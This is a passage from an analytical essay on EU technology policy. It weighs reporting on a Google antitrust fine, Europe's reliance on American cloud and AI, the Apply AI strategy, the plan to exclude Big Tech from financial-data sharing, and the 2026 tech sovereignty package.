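So the pressure did not stop enforcement, but it is harder to say whether it delayed the fine or made it smaller. Handelsblatt was right in May about both the size and the timing, which makes its sources on the earlier episode more credible. The fine was also small for Google, at about a quarter of 1 per cent of the $403 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, had in 2025. But EU officials denied that the timing had anything to do with trade, and Ribera called the cases "complicated". Google also introduced new Play store fees on 30 June and had begun testing changes to its search results, and the Commission credited it with progress on both. Those concessions could explain a later and lower fine without pressure from Trump, although Google might have made them sooner if it had been fairly sure of paying billions in March.

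A fine also provides no information about cases the Commission chose not to pursue. The best evidence on these is the newspaper's January 2026 article, which The Irish Times republished without a byline as *EU readies tougher tech enforcement in 2026 as Trump warns of retaliation*. European officials acknowledged that they had concentrated their DSA work on subjects on which Europe and the US agreed, such as protecting children and fighting fraud. They said this was partly a strategic choice because of the political sensitivities, which means that, by their own account, politics affected which cases came first.

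They had reason to be careful, because in December 2025, the month of X's fine, the US barred five people from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner whom it called the mastermind of the DSA. The Commission still opened the Grok case the following month and fined Google six months later.

### Delayed merger reform

Moens's reporting on Ribera also covered a dispute with much less American involvement. In September 2025 she reported that officials and dealmakers were growing frustrated that Ribera had not explained how she would reform merger control, the Commission's power to review and block large mergers. PYMNTS's *EU Antitrust Chief Faces Pressure Over Merger Policy Uncertainty* (2025) summarises their complaint that the uncertainty was holding up investment decisions. Von der Leyen had asked Ribera for an approach "more supportive of companies scaling up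 in global markets", according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and Ribera had promised to update the guidelines on how the Commission judges mergers. The Commission can rewrite these guidelines itself, but it needs the member states' agreement to change the merger law. In November Ribera ruled out reopening the law, according to *Ribera fights to safeguard rulebook after first year as EU competition chief* (Crofts, 2025). PYMNTS later reported that von der Leyen wanted rules that would help create "European champions", while Ribera refused to weaken the safeguards against corporate consolidation. Their disagreement about the purpose of the reform was therefore probably part of the reason for the delay Moens described.

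## Reporting on Europe's dependence on American technology

Von der Leyen's wish for "European champions" is part of a wider aim that EU politicians call technological or digital sovereignty. They want Europe to depend less on foreign suppliers of cloud computing, AI, chips and other technology. Fines do little to reduce this dependence, because Google can pay one and rearrange its search results, and European companies will still keep their data in its data centres.

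The people quoted in Moens's reporting often mean different policies by the word. Some want to build up European suppliers through investment and simpler rules, and leave customers free to buy from anyone. Others want public bodies to favour European suppliers, which limits only the state's choice. The most drastic policy is to exclude foreign companies from a market, so that private customers can't choose them either. The two sides regularly treat arguments against exclusion as arguments against building up European suppliers, though they may not be.

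Most republished copies and summaries of the Financial Times articles on this subject leave out the reporters' names, so Moens may have shared the reporting with colleagues.

### What Europe buys from America

The fullest account is a July 2025 feature, which The Irish Times republished as *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?* Its main evidence is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the European market for cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing power in someone else's data centre. Google and Apple supply most of Europe's mobile operating systems, Google dominates search, and ChatGPT is the leading AI chatbot.

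European officials worried about the Cloud Act, an American law that lets US authorities demand data from American providers even if the servers are in Europe. They also worried that Washington could order those providers to stop serving Europe. Zach Meyers of the think tank CERRE said the US had moved from complaining about European tech enforcement to linking its objections to tariff threats, and sometimes to security decisions.

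The French cloud provider OVHcloud benefited from these fears. Its chief executive, Benjamin Revcolevschi, was meeting digital ministers almost every week. He said the company had been talking about sovereignty for 20 years, but that since Trump's election "this is truly a different world". The Commission was negotiating with OVHcloud and others about moving some of its own cloud services away from American companies. These meetings and negotiations are good evidence of political interest, but they don't show that European providers could take over much of the work. Dariusz Standerski, a Polish digital official, doubted that there was enough to buy: "You need to have something to buy which is produced in the European Union."

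The American companies responded with "sovereign" clouds, which keep data and operational control within a particular territory. Google offered systems that need no connection to other networks, Amazon set up independent governance for its European organisation, and Microsoft promised to sue the US government if necessary to protect its European customers' access. Revcolevschi replied that storing data locally or encrypting it was not enough. He was selling a rival product, but he was right that encryption does not help a customer whose service has been switched off. A lawsuit would help that customer only if a court acted quickly.

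The feature's AI example was the French developer Mistral, once hailed as a potential global leader. It had lost ground to American rivals and, like many others, was surprised by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The feature blamed a wider shortage of finance, especially venture capital, along with regulatory uncertainty and a fragmented market. That September, the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. *Europe is finally flexing its innovation muscles*, a Financial Times column (Thornhill, 2026), reported that three young AI companies had raised $2.8 billion between them by June 2026. One is in Paris, but the other two are in London, outside the EU.

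Nobody knows what independence would cost. EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure, put the necessary investment at €300 billion over ten years, while other estimates ran to €5 trillion, a gap so wide that the figures can hardly describe the same project. Gaia-X, a Franco-German network of linked cloud providers, is usually cited as a warning because it was meant to challenge the American providers and failed. Christian Klein, who runs the German software group SAP, thought infrastructure was the wrong target because Europe was short of people who could apply AI. Andy Yen, the founder of the Swiss privacy-software company Proton, disagreed and called the cost of switching "an investment in the future".

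The sharpest disagreement was over public purchasing. Stéphane Séjourné, the commissioner for industrial strategy, called favouring European bidders a "first step", and the French industry minister, Marc Ferracci, wanted "Buy European" clauses to cover cloud data centres. Officials were still working out how to reconcile such clauses with a World Trade Organisation agreement that requires equal treatment of domestic and foreign bidders. Alexandre Roure of the Big Tech trade association CCIA objected to "blunt market access restrictions" and said the EU should instead finish its single market and stop cloud vendors from locking customers in. The feature describes Séjourné's planned procurement law both as favouring Europeans and as excluding foreign bidders from public tenders, without distinguishing between the two.

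### Kilcoyne's reply

Matthew Kilcoyne responded in a letter that the feature had focused on the wrong question. He argued that European companies use American cloud services and AI because these work better, so the EU should speed up technology adoption and foster new companies instead of spending billions on replicas of American ones.

Kilcoyne was a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft among the donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. He had also criticised the Commission's reported plan to replace Microsoft's cloud with OVHcloud or another European provider as costly and symbolic, according to his ITIF staff profile, *Matthew Kilcoyne*. The donors have an obvious interest in that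 conclusion, but others have reached a similar one. Campanella (2025), in *Europe's AI Strategy Must Prioritize Tech's Diffusion*, argued that Europe could win by spreading AI through its economy even if it never pioneered the technology. Quattrucci and Botero Arcila, in *Europe has a competitiveness problem. But it's not what you think*, wrote that policymakers were fixated on competing with the US and neglected adoption.

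Kilcoyne's letter makes a fairly strong argument about growth, since a hospital or a machine-tool maker gains from good software wherever it comes from. But the best-known study of Europe's productivity gap, Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission, attributes the gap to both slow adoption and a shortage of European tech companies. It also found that, excluding the tech sector, EU productivity grew about as fast as America's over the previous 20 years. That suggests the shortage of companies greatly slowed Europe's productivity growth, and that adopting American products faster would not fix the shortage.

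The letter's larger weakness is that it addresses the quality of American technology rather than Europe's dependence on it. Even if American cloud services are better in every respect, a government might still pay for a worse European one as insurance, just as it stores gas it hopes not to need. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price and on the chance that Washington would interfere with the American service. If that chance is negligible, Kilcoyne is right, but otherwise adopting American technology faster makes the problem worse.

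### The Apply AI strategy

Three months later the Commission tried to encourage both the use of AI and European suppliers. On 5 October 2025 the Financial Times reported on a draft of its Apply AI strategy, which would promote European-made AI tools in sectors such as healthcare, defence and manufacturing, according to Reuters' *EU to unveil new AI strategy* (2025). The Decoder's *The EU plans a new AI strategy* adds that the draft called AI a "strategic asset" and gave governments a central role in creating demand for European generative AI. It also proposed European command-and-control tools for the military and "sovereign frontier models", meaning home-grown versions of the most advanced AI, for defence in space. The €1 billion in funding would come from existing programmes.

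The Commission published the strategy on 8 October, a day later than the newspaper had expected. The main points had survived:

| Point | Draft, as reported | Published strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Money | €1 billion from existing programmes | €1 billion from existing programmes |
| European suppliers | Promote European-made AI tools | Organisations should adopt AI "building on European solutions" |
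| Public sector | Governments to drive demand | "Buy European AI", especially for public bodies |
| Open source | More demand for European open-source tools | Focus on European open-source tools |

The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Apply AI* (2025), contains the quotation about European solutions. Virkkunen's speech, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, includes the "buy European" approach. The report held up better than the one on the AI Act a month later, probably because the Commission had only three days left to change this draft before publication.

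The strategy only weakly favours European suppliers, though. It "encourages" public bodies to buy European AI, in Virkkunen's word, but a strategy paper cannot oblige them to. The €1 billion is also tiny compared with EuroStack's €300 billion, and presumably has to come from some other programme. EU AI Policy Monitor's *EU launches strategy to foster ‘sovereign’ AI ecosystem*, a newsletter whose writers saw the text early, asked whether redirecting the money was worthwhile and noted that a plan mainly about adoption now came with "more sovereignty language". The strategy did not satisfy Kilcoyne's side either. The Center for Data Innovation (2025) warned the same day that Europe would fall further behind unless it also fixed its restrictive regulations.

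### Keeping Big Tech out of financial data

The clearest example of exclusion is a September 2025 story about bank and insurance data. Since 2018, EU customers have been able to let an authorised company read their payment accounts. The proposed Financial Data Access regulation (FiDA) would have extended this to products such as savings, investments and insurance. With a customer's permission, an app could then use data on all their finances to suggest a better mortgage.

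*EU to block Big Tech from new financial data sharing system* (2025), a syndicated copy of the story in The Irish Times, reported that the EU was moving to exclude Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon from the system. An EU diplomat said that on this law, unlike others, the big platforms were "actually losing the lobbying fight". Germany had suggested the exclusion in a document to other governments, partly to "protect the digital sovereignty of consumers".

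Besides sovereignty, there was a commercial motive. Banks feared that the platforms would come between them and their customers and keep most of the profit from knowing how people spend. They had lobbied to restrict access, and the European Parliament took up their concerns before the Commission and Berlin did. Kay Jebelli of the tech lobby group Chamber of Progress replied that the big banks were "the current gatekeepers". His remark was also self-interested, but it was fair, since the banks already held the data. *Should open finance exclude gatekeepers in the EU?*, by Arnal and Andersson, describes a middle way proposed by researchers at the think tank CEPS: stronger supervision of the platforms.

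The diplomats expected Big Tech's "almost certain defeat" in talks that were entering their final stages. They judged the mood correctly but were wrong about the talks, which were still unfinished in April 2026. That month governments received an informal paper, the European Commission's *Options for finalising trilogue negotiations* (2026), which noted that nothing had happened on the Parliament's side since a meeting in June 2025, three months before the story. Governments were also still divided. Many wanted to deny the gatekeepers only the new licence for financial information services and stop them from combining the data with their own. Many others wanted to shut them out even if they already held another financial licence.

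On 4 November 2026 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the whole proposal within six months. It saw no prospect of a majority in the Council, according to Domain Brief's *Die EU-Kommission will den Entwurf zum Zugang zu Finanzdaten zurückziehen*. IT Finanzmagazin's *EU will bei FIDA den Stecker ziehen* (2026) reported that banks and insurers welcomed the decision, while financial start-ups warned that data would remain inaccessible.

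Neither the American platforms nor the European start-ups that the exclusion was supposed to help got the access they wanted. Padraig Nolan (2026) argues in *AI's Back Door to Finance* that the platforms may even end up with an advantage. Without a legal right to the data, a company has to negotiate with each bank, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users has more to offer than a start-up. This is plausible, though a bank that fears Google has good reason to refuse it a deal. Still, the start-ups have clearly lost the advantage they would have had under a law that let them in and kept Google out. The exclusion would also have missed smaller American companies. In November 2026 Perplexity, an AI search company, and Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, launched an AI finance service in 17 European countries under existing payment-account rules.

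### Walker's "competitive paradox" and the June 2026 package

In February 2026, as EU leaders met in Belgium to discuss competitiveness, Google's Kent Walker gave the Financial Times the American companies' case against the EU's push for tech sovereignty. He said the EU faced a "competitive paradox" because it wanted growth while restricting the technologies needed to achieve it. Slashdot's *Google Warns EU Risks Undermining Own Competitiveness With Tech Sovereignty Push* (2026) summarises the interview. Walker also warned against barriers that would make some of the world's best technology harder to use, especially while it was advancing so quickly.

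Google sells cloud services and AI in Europe, so it would lose business if the EU put up such walls. The warning is still reasonable if the EU excludes products that have no good European equivalent. It applies much less to a policy of building European suppliers, since a new French data centre doesn't stop anyone from using Google's.

The Commission published its technology sovereignty package in the first week of June 2026. According to the July 2025 feature, the package's cloud measures were expected by the end of that year. Thornhill describes proposals to encourage investment in cloud infrastructure, chip manufacturing and cheaper energy, aiming to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within seven years. About €200 billion, mostly private, would pay for it. The Commission also wanted to promote open-source technology, which users can inspect, modify and run without depending on a single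 vendor. That could reduce the €264 billion Europe spends each year on mainly American proprietary IT.

On this evidence, the package did not bear out Walker's warning. It was mostly about building, and the Commission said in its definition that sovereignty should remain grounded in "openness, partnership and fair competition". Thornhill, who liked the package, still listed a stronger European preference in public purchasing among the things the EU had yet to deliver.

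The package's mandatory system for scoring the safety of foreign technology could later prove Walker right. Some entrepreneurs compared it to an "invisible compliance tax", according to The Week's *Europe*, a press round-up. The system will mean some paperwork for companies if the scores only inform buyers, but it will work as a wall if public bodies have to reject products with low scores. Much depends on what Parliament and Council do with the proposal.

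The package may also do less for Europe's independence than its name implies, because American companies can build some of the new data centres and fill them with American chips. Thornhill's own example of success is €75 billion of investment in France from Japan's SoftBank. In November 2026 the European Commission promised further action on chips, data and computing power, including equity funding, in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026). Equity funding would address ownership more directly, since a company that can raise enough money in Europe has less need of a foreign investor.
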